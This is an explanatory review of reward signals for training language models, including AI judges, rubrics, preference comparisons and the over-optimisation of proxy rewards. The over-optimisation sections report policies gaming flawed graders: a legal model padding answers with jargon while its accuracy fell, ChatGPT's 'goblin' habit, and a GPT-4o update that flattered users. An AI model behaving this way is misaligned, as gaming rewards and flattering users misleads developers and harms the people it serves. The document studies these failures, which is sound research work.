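The answer key that takes the least human work is one the model generates itself. In Shao and colleagues' majority-vote test, the original model answered each question 64 times, and its most common answer became the label. Training on these labels raised the score by 27.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct answers. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, repeats the vote as the model changes and trains on the test questions without using their answers. Shao and colleagues found that this method worked well on Qwen models but often did not improve other model families.

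Voting can help because it usually produces the right label when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose the right answer is 12, and 30 of the 64 attempts give 12, 20 give 15, and the rest are scattered. The vote selects 12, and training makes the model give that answer more consistently. If instead 20 attempts give 12 and 30 give 15, the vote selects 15, and training removes the right answer, which the model used to find almost a third of the time.

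Zhu and Kang's experiment shows the second case on its own, because their wrong answers came from the same kind of vote. Whether voting helps overall depends on how many questions fall into each group, which depends on how good the model already is at the task. Voting helps least on the hardest questions, where the most common answer is likely to be wrong. The model also stops learning from a question once all its attempts agree, whether or not they are right. The reward rises in both cases, so a developer needs correct answers to at least some questions to tell which is happening.

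## Comparisons, AI judges and rubrics as cheaper rewards

Majority voting works only when a program can tell whether answers match, as it can with numbers. Two good summaries of the same article may share no sentences, and no answer key could list every good summary, so someone has to judge each attempt. Training can involve tens of thousands of attempts. Developers cut the cost by asking people an easier question, such as which of two summaries is better, by asking a language model instead, or by having experts write a rubric once that a model then applies many times.

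### Fitting a reward to people's choices

People find it hard to say consistently whether an attempt deserves 6 or 7 out of 10, but easier to say which of two attempts is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned such choices into a reward for simulated robots and video games. As the policy practises, a computer picks pairs of one- to two-second video clips from its attempts. A person marks the better clip or calls a tie. A second network, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that predict these choices. The policy trains on the scores, and its new attempts supply the next clips.

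If the reward model gives two clips the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person chooses A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the gap between them matters. Training then reduces the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, which is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Each choice of A widens the gap slightly, and each choice of B narrows it by almost three times as much. If people choose A 90% of the time, these updates balance at a gap of about 2.2.

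People also make careless mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of choices were random. The predicted probability then never exceeds 95%, and one wrong click on an obvious pair barely changes the scores.

With 700 human comparisons per task, policies for eight simulated robots performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and five hours per task. Five hours at the American minimum wage cost about $36, compared with $25 for computing. People had to keep making comparisons throughout training because policies exploited a reward model fitted only to early attempts.

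The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour nobody had a reward for, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The figures are rough because the researchers supplied those comparisons themselves and ran each experiment with human feedback on the standard tasks only once.

### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two attempts does not record how much better the chosen one was. Suppose one medical assistant gives the right dose where a second gives a dangerous one, but the second writes two slightly friendlier emails. The second wins two of the three comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses a similar medical example and proves that no algorithm can always find the best model from such choices alone.

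A reward model recovers some of the missing information. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, people choose more consistently when the difference between two answers is large, and the logistic formula turns that consistency into a gap between scores. But consistency also depends on how easily people notice a difference. If 95% of raters prefer a tidy layout, the gap is 2.9. If only half of them notice a dangerous dose and the others choose at random, 75% choose the safe answer, and the gap is 1.1. The reward model would then give more credit for layout than for safety. Raters with medical training would notice the dose more often, but they cost more.

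Buying more comparisons from the same raters would only measure those gaps more precisely. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) argues that even a large supply of new comparisons can fail to improve a model, or can make it much worse, because the format of the data is the limitation.

### Asking a language model to choose

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced some of the human raters with a language model. They wrote 16 principles for choosing the less harmful of two responses. One was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The model in training wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, many meant to provoke harmful answers. A second model received the conversation, a randomly selected principle and both responses, marked A and B. The researchers used the probabilities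 it gave to the two letters as the label, so an uncertain judgement might count as 60:40 instead of a full vote for one response.

A reward model learned from these labels and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied over 40% of the data. Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, although long training also led it to add stock reassurances. The test favoured the AI labels because the human labels came from an earlier project whose workers tended to reward refusals, whereas the workers who compared the assistants were told to prefer responses in which the assistant explained its objections.

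Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one policy on human choices and another on choices by PaLM 2 Large, then the largest PaLM 2 language model. Human raters compared both policies with the model that training started from.

| Result | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
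| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared the two policies' summaries directly, each won half the time. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and raters may have mistaken length for quality. Correcting for length lowered the win rates for summaries to 61% and 59%.

Lee and colleagues estimated that a comparison costs $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from a model. Labelling all 92,000 pairs of summaries in their collection would cost about $62,000 with people or $5,500 with a model. The human price was Google's rate for simple classification work, so a model would save more if it could replace a doctor or a lawyer.

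The model's choices matched people's in 78% of pairs, while people agreed with one another in 73–77%. This comparison makes the model look better than it was, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. They also showed the model each pair in both orders. PaLM 2 Large favoured the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest model did so in 56%. Averaging the two verdicts removes this bias, but opposite verdicts average to nearly 50:50, and the reward model learns very little from such a label.

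### How far judges agree with experts

Stronger models are better judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 0.43. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with one another on every quality except soundness, which is arguably what a reward for research most needs to measure.

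*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) presents a similar result for complete research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts about which of two reports was better in 68% of cases, while two experts agreed with each other in 58%. The test used only ten pairs, and the uncertainty range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%.

Agreeing with experts as often as they agree with one another is a low standard when they disagree this much, and a model that meets it can still be a worse source of rewards than the experts. Experts have different biases, so averaging scores from five of them cancels some of the error. Five scores from one model probably share the same biases, which averaging doesn't remove and a policy can learn to exploit.

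Some of those quirks favour machine-written text. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a judge from the Qwen family gave them an Elo rating of 310 and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. With a gap that large, the lower-rated side would almost never win a comparison. The judge was moderately good at checking whether a review covered the expected papers, where its correlation with the experts was 0.55, but it was worse at telling good analysis from plausible mistakes.

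*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases, including favouring an answer for its position or because most people supposedly prefer it. Overall susceptibility was 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2% for the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Claude still scored 19.5% on the bias towards supposedly popular answers. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that better judges still have these biases to a lesser degree.

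### Rubrics

AI judges are more reliable when they answer specific questions. *SecRespond* (2026) tested how well AI agents handle break-ins to computer systems, using a detailed rubric (a list of criteria for a particular task). Three AI judges and a human security expert applied the rubric to the same sample of work. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96, and on 98% of the items they differed by at most one point. None of the judges noticeably favoured models from its own family. With only one expert, the result shows that the judges applied the rubric as that expert did, but not that the rubric was right.

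To use a rubric as a reward, a judge checks each criterion separately and a program combines the results. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write this as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. They used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

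Suppose someone with chest pain asks for advice. A good answer tells them to call an ambulance (essential), asks about their medication (important), explains possible causes (optional) and avoids false reassurance (pitfall). An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores $1.9/2.9 = 0.66$. One that only mentions the ambulance and avoids false reassurance gets the same score, though a doctor would prefer it. Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weights.

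They tested several training signals on Qwen2.5-7B with 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written criteria. The table gives scores on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's score, with no further guidance | 23.9% |
| AI judge's score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
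| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a rubric thus led to results about 11 points higher than asking it for a bare score. Models wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones, but only when they had a reference answer to work from. Part of the gain may be specific to the judge, because GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the paper's main tests.

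### Where the experts' time goes

Applying a rubric costs almost nothing. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model for 50 steps on prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. With 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, the judge graded 12,800 answers, checking about 95,000 criteria in total. The total bill was about $12, or a tenth of a cent per answer. The model improved most in style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria about facts and content.

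Experts now spend their time writing the rubric. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Surge AI, which sells such work. An expert writes a prompt and a reference answer, reads several models' responses, restates what the user really wants, and then writes 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviews the criteria, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

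The expert also tests the judge on every criterion. They grade the reference answer by hand and check that the judge's verdict matches. Then they edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The expert had to specify that alliteration meant repeating stressed consonants at the start of words.

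Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 of these prompts. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, almost to the level of a model about 60 times larger that hadn't been trained on them. The smaller model also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests. Mehta and colleagues don't report what the prompts cost. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, 1,000 prompts would cost $200,000 to $2 million, thousands of times what the judge cost in *Autorubric*.

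A model can also write the rubrics. In *EvoRubric* (2026), generating rubrics with GPT-4.1 throughout a training run cost about $186. But *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that model-written rubrics were considerably worse than human ones at identifying the better of two responses, on 1,147 deliberately difficult pairs. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found that simpler generators named most of the criteria in experts' financial rubrics without giving the correct values, so a judge might be told to check for "the right growth rate", for example, and have to work out the number itself.

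Model-written rubrics are getting closer to expert-written ones. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates good responses from bad, then adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. The resulting scores were 9% closer to those from expert rubrics than the best competing method's. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on these rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on a rival generator's. Experts still seem to have an advantage in knowing facts that the model doesn't, but they can supply those facts in a reference answer, which takes less time to write than a full rubric.

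### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Comparisons can be useful even when nobody judges the individual pairs. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, gave the same prompts to two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. They used these pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization. This method applies the logistic formula without a separate reward model and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

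The student's average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The standard data for the student, with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of grading by GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5, about the same as the student's starting score, so it was not really weak. But the student also improved when the answers came from clearly worse models. Two Llama models that scored 55.5 and 38.7 raised its average to 61.1, and two Qwen models that scored 45.8 and 34.3 raised it to 59.3.

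In an earlier test on eight benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 63.9 to 56.1 when it imitated the better answer in each pair of weak answers, but rose to 64.5 when it learned from the comparison between the two. Which answer was labelled better also mattered. The model scored 64.3 when it learned to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model, and fell to 63.2 when the researchers swapped the labels.

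Results on school mathematics show why relative quality can be enough. The larger Qwen model solved 77.7% of one set of problems and the smaller one 66.2%. If their mistakes were independent, only the larger model would be right on 26% of problems, and only the smaller one on 15%. When exactly one answer is right, a label that always prefers the larger model's answer would therefore be correct 64% of the time. Many labels are wrong, but on average they push the student towards correct answers. A mistake that both models make appears in both answers, so its effects largely cancel, whereas imitation would train the student on it at full weight.

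Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for simple classifiers, each of which is a direction in a space with many dimensions. A classifier's alignment with the correct direction is 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than chance. Suppose the student's alignment is $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, the better teacher's is $\alpha_c = 0.5$ and the worse teacher's is $\alpha_r = 0.2$. A student that imitated the better teacher completely would end up with that teacher's alignment of 0.5. A small step along the difference between the teachers instead has a useful effect proportional to

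$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) = 0.3 \times 0.36 \approx 0.11$$

The difference also contains the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these rarely align with the student's errors, so they do little damage at first. If training continues too long, the student learns the teachers' errors too. The useful effect shrinks to zero as the student approaches perfection.

A pair of answers shows which one is better, but not how far the model should go in that direction. In one experiment, a model that normally used about six bold headings per answer was trained on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, and it ended up writing 81. Correctly ordered pairs can also make a model worse. This happened to an 8-billion-parameter student trained on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model paired with answers from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, possibly because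 training made both answers less probable and both were better than the student's own.

Someone must also know which source is better. Size was a good guide for these models, and choosing the larger model's response agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 80.5% of pairs. Standard tests with known answers had already shown that the larger models were usually better, but on a task that nobody can grade, a developer would have to assume that the same ordering holds.

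## What happens when a policy exploits a flawed reward

A grader that overrates one attempt in a hundred looks reliable on a fixed set of attempts, because the error barely changes the average score. But training makes high-scoring attempts more common, and overrated attempts score high, so the policy produces more and more of the attempts that the grader gets wrong. Researchers call the result over-optimisation, where the proxy reward (the easily obtained score used in training) keeps rising while true quality falls.

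### Choosing the best of many attempts

The effect appears even without training. In best-of-$n$ selection, a policy makes $n$ attempts at a task and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose the proxy uses a camera to score how straight a car has parked. In 20% of attempts the car parks properly and gets 0.9. In 79% it parks crooked and gets 0.5. In the remaining 1% it mounts the pavement and stops flat against a wall. This parking is useless, but it gets 1.0 because the car is perfectly straight.

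The program picks a car on the pavement whenever the $n$ attempts include one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. It picks a properly parked car when the attempts include at least one of those and none on the pavement, which happens with probability $0.99^n - 0.79^n$.

| Attempts | Average score of the chosen attempt | Chosen car is properly parked | Chosen car is on the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
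| 1 | 0.59 | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 57% | 4% |
| 14 | 0.90 | 83% | 13% |
| 64 | 0.95 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 0.99 | 8% | 92% |

Picking the highest-scoring attempt gives better results as the number of attempts grows to 14, and worse results after that. With 256 attempts, the result is worse than taking the first attempt, even though the score has kept rising. An ordinary test of the camera would give little warning of this, because it scores a randomly chosen proper attempt higher than a randomly chosen bad one in 79 cases out of 80.

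Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version. If a flaw affects only the top-scoring fraction $\delta$ of attempts, it can change the average true quality of the attempt chosen from $n$ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ of the possible range. The flaw therefore has almost no effect on average quality until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. A developer who has seen steady improvement up to 32 attempts can't assume that it continues up to 1,000.

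Real reward models often still work when used to pick the best of a moderate number of answers. Gui and colleagues examined public collections with 32 answers per question, covering five kinds of task, and found that failures from this kind of selection were rare and all occurred in code generation. They also used four reward models to choose among up to 256 answers to mathematics problems. None caused a statistically reliable decline when given both the question and the answer. When the reward models were given only the answers, one of them performed best when choosing among four and was six percentage points worse with 256.

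The size of the errors matters as well as their frequency. A pass-or-fail reward limits how wrong any one grade can be, but a continuous score may not. Gui and colleagues show that if errors follow a bell curve of the same width for good and bad attempts, more selection never lowers average quality. If errors are occasionally enormous, the highest-scoring attempt is eventually just the one with the luckiest error, and selection becomes no better than choosing at random. So even errors unrelated to quality can make average quality rise and then fall as selection increases.

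Selection can do worse than random choice when the grader is less consistent about bad attempts than about good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves, with averages $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one after roughly $n^\star$ attempts, where

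$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If the averages differ by 1 point and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about 7 attempts. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, it comes at about 3,000. A small difference in consistency can therefore determine whether a grader is safe for the number of attempts a developer plans.

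Reinforcement learning searches harder than best-of-n selection, because it changes what the policy attempts next. An idealised version multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\lambda$ is the strength of training, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the parking example, the policy parks properly 83% of the time at $\lambda = 10$, but at $\lambda = 50$ it parks properly 12% of the time and on the pavement 88%.

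### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured these curves for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track both the gold and proxy scores throughout optimisation.

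They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the answers that the new policy gives, work out how many times more probable each has become, and average the natural logarithms. If every answer has become ten times as probable, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. For best-of-n selection it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.7 for 14 attempts and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score followed

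$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n selection and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

for reinforcement learning, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they turn into losses. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

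The first curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the peak is at $d = 2$, which best-of-n selection reaches with about 150 attempts. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak's height and the $d$ at which it occurs, and selection would then need about 24 million attempts to reach it. Best-of-n selection with a good proxy may therefore never reach the decline. Reinforcement learning can reach it, because its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

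Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Under reinforcement learning $\alpha$ hardly changed, so a larger reward model mostly postponed the decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not improve it. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point made it stop earlier on the same curve without raising the curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

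One riddle from their experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But the best of 30,000 was a long-winded definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is therefore flawed too. The curves show how a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but not any further gap between those labels and what people want.

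A similar decline occurs when the true score comes from known answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, its answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences.

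Buying more cheap comparisons raises the peak slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They argue that the best achievable gain grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. Their results for the smallest proxy fit $\log M$ almost as well, and if the gain is proportional to that, it would about double over the same range. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The theory also implies that the safe KL divergence grows only with $\log M$, so a developer with little data should stop training early.

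### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in a commercial product. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that these uses were concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 80 times as often per answer as it did elsewhere.

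OpenAI trained a nerdy personality with a reward for playful style. The reward unintentionally favoured the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, it tended to score answers containing them higher than other answers to the same tasks. The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion without that instruction. OpenAI believes that answers containing the words then entered the training data for later models, which strengthened the habit. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

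OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are about the cheapest feedback a company can get. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, but it has not isolated the effect of the clicks.

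Before the release, automatic tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The trial relied partly on the same kind of clicks as the reward, so it was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with them. Newer models may exploit graders less often. Barber and Denain report that models improved in this respect over the year before their interviews, but not enough for task builders to stop guarding against such exploits.

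### Stopping early and asking the expert again

If experts notice faults that cheap measures miss, a developer could let a cheap proxy do most of the grading and consult the expert only when the proxy stops working. Gao and colleagues estimated how much this might help. Suppose a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and the developer trains a new reward model on fresh feedback for each round. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$, so going from one round to two raises it as much as going from two to four.

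In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested a method of this kind on two tasks that no program can grade. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI safety research. Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, stood in for human experts, critiquing each piece in detail and scoring it out of 100. The proxy was another copy of the small model used as the policy.

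Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took about 100,000 graded samples. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, and they treated these gains as the full performance gap. Training on the unimproved proxy recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans, or about 3 and 7 points. Even these results required the expert to grade samples every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could keep the last version of the policy before quality fell.

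The researchers then tried to improve the proxy by rewriting its instructions. The expert graded ten pieces of work and wrote a rubric based on its critiques and the proxy's mistakes. They generated 10 to 20 such rubrics, compared the resulting scores with the expert's on 800 to 960 other samples, and combined the best three. After every 50 steps of training the policy on this proxy, the expert graded 100 new samples. If quality had not fallen noticeably, training continued. Otherwise training stopped, the expert graded fresh work, and the process started again with new rubrics.

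This recovered up to 35% of the gap on both tasks, using 50 times fewer expert samples than direct training for stories and 30 times fewer for plans. It clearly improved on the unimproved proxy for stories, where the proxy had recovered 8%, but not for plans, where the proxy had recovered 39%. Rubrics from later rounds added little to the improvement from the first.

Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy's parameters instead of its instructions, worked much better. The expert graded an initial batch of 3,000 to 20,000 stories, or 3,000 to 6,000 plans, and the proxy learned to reproduce the critiques and scores. Every few hundred steps, the expert graded a new batch, half as large and written by the current policy, and the proxy trained on that too. The first batch had to be large because training on a small number of stories made the proxy agree less with the expert than before.

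| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Expert samples | Plans: gap recovered | Expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unimproved proxy | 8% | Only for checks | 39% | Only for checks |
| New instructions | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller batches | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, largest batches | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | More than with smaller batches |

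The critiques mattered more than the scores. Ye and Benton trained another proxy to predict only the expert's scores for stories, using as many samples as in their largest run. Quality began to fall within 200 steps after every update. They also gave the proxy the expert's comments without the score and had it write its own critique and score. They discarded outputs that mentioned the comments, then trained the proxy to produce the rest without the comments in its input. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on the same amount of full feedback. A critique explains which features of a story deserve credit, which otherwise have to be inferred from the score. However, the scores-only proxy produced a number immediately, while the others wrote a critique first, and this difference may explain part of its weakness.

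Another test supports using fresh feedback. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original story-writing policy with proxies from different rounds. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not. The later proxies had also seen more stories in total, so the test doesn't show whether fresher stories or more of them made the difference. On plans, further rounds often failed to bring the proxy much closer to the expert.

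Detecting the decline takes a large share of the expert's samples. With new instructions, most of the samples were used to choose between proxies and check for over-optimisation, while writing a rubric took only ten. A run of 500 steps with a check every 50 steps needs 1,000 expert samples for the checks alone. Ye and Benton tested whether the correlation between the proxy's scores and the expert's could give a warning with fewer samples. The correlation was useful for choosing between similar proxies, but measuring it took around 1,000 samples, and quality sometimes fell while it was still positive.

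These differences would be expensive if human experts did the work. The figures for stories imply that direct training took about 150,000 samples. If a person needs 20 minutes to read and criticise a story, earns $45 an hour and costs the developer $67.50 an hour, direct training would cost about $3.4 million. Recovering 80% of the gap with 7,500 samples would cost about $170,000, and recovering all of it with 50,000 would cost about $1.1 million. Training would also be slower, because an update with 1,500 stories would take 500 hours of work, or about a week for a dozen people.

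Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. Their stand-in experts also make the problem easier than human experts would. The stand-ins never tire, and their grades for the same story typically vary by only 4 or 5 points, whereas several human experts might want different things from a story. The same expert model supplied both the feedback and the final measure of quality, so if a policy learned to exploit a preference peculiar to Opus, that would count as recovered performance.

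## Learning from imperfect demonstrations

A policy that only copies recordings has no grader to exploit, but the recordings have faults. They often come from several people of varying skill, and even a good operator makes mistakes. Plain behavioural cloning treats every recorded action as correct.

### What cloning does with a mixture

The cloning objective is highest when the policy gives each action a probability equal to its share of the recordings. Suppose ten recordings cover the same spot, and the driver turns the wheel at the right moment in seven and too late in three. A policy that turns at the right moment with probability 0.7 scores $0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3 = -0.61$. Raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the score to −0.76, because the policy now gives the late turn a probability of only 0.1. The best clone therefore turns too late 30% of the time, as the driver did.

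A policy that outputs a single steering angle can do even worse. If half the drivers avoid a pillar by steering 20 degrees left and the other half by steering 20 degrees right, the angle with the smallest average squared error is zero, which steers the car straight into the pillar.

A policy trained by imitation can do better than its demonstrator if the demonstrator's mistakes are random. Suppose a driver chooses between two actions at each of 50 steps and picks the wrong one at random 10% of the time. Only 0.5% of the driver's attempts contain no mistake. If the training data includes five recordings of each situation and the policy always takes the most common action, it is wrong in about 0.9% of situations and completes 65% of its attempts without a mistake. Real situations never repeat exactly, so a network has to pool similar ones, but the same principle applies. Taking the most common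 action doesn't correct habitual mistakes, such as usually turning too late.

### Penalising blind agreement

The 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues applies its correlated-agreement penalty to demonstrations under the name PeerBC. The policy maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(\tilde a_i|s_i)\big] - \xi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(\tilde a_k|s_j)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary cloning. The second is the penalty, where the state $s_j$ and the action $\tilde a_k$ come from separate random draws. The method needs no extra labels, only a value for the penalty $\xi$.

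The penalty helps most when a demonstrator's mistakes favour one action. Suppose half of all situations call for steering left and half for steering right. A driver steers right by mistake in 60% of the situations that call for left, and never makes the opposite mistake. Right is then the driver's most common action in both kinds of situation, so a clone that follows the majority is wrong half the time. But the driver steers left 40% of the time when left is correct, compared with 20% overall. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, then at $\xi = 1$ steering left in those situations scores $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ and steering right scores $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so PeerBC chooses left.

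Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how often the resulting policy differs from a perfect expert. With $N$ recorded pairs and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{1+\xi}{1-e_+-e_-}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

With $N = 10{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$, $\xi = 1$ and noise rates that sum to 0.4, the limit is $3.33 \times 0.027$, or about 9%. An error rate that high would mean about nine wrong actions in a 100-step attempt, even before errors compound. Ten times as many pairs would lower the limit to about 3%.

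The proof assumes that errors don't depend on the situation, that there are only two actions, and that the pairs are independent, but neighbouring moments of one recording are not independent. The paper states that the limit holds for any $\xi$, but the nervous driver is a counterexample, because if $\xi$ is below 1/3, the highest-scoring policy steers right everywhere, however many recordings there are.

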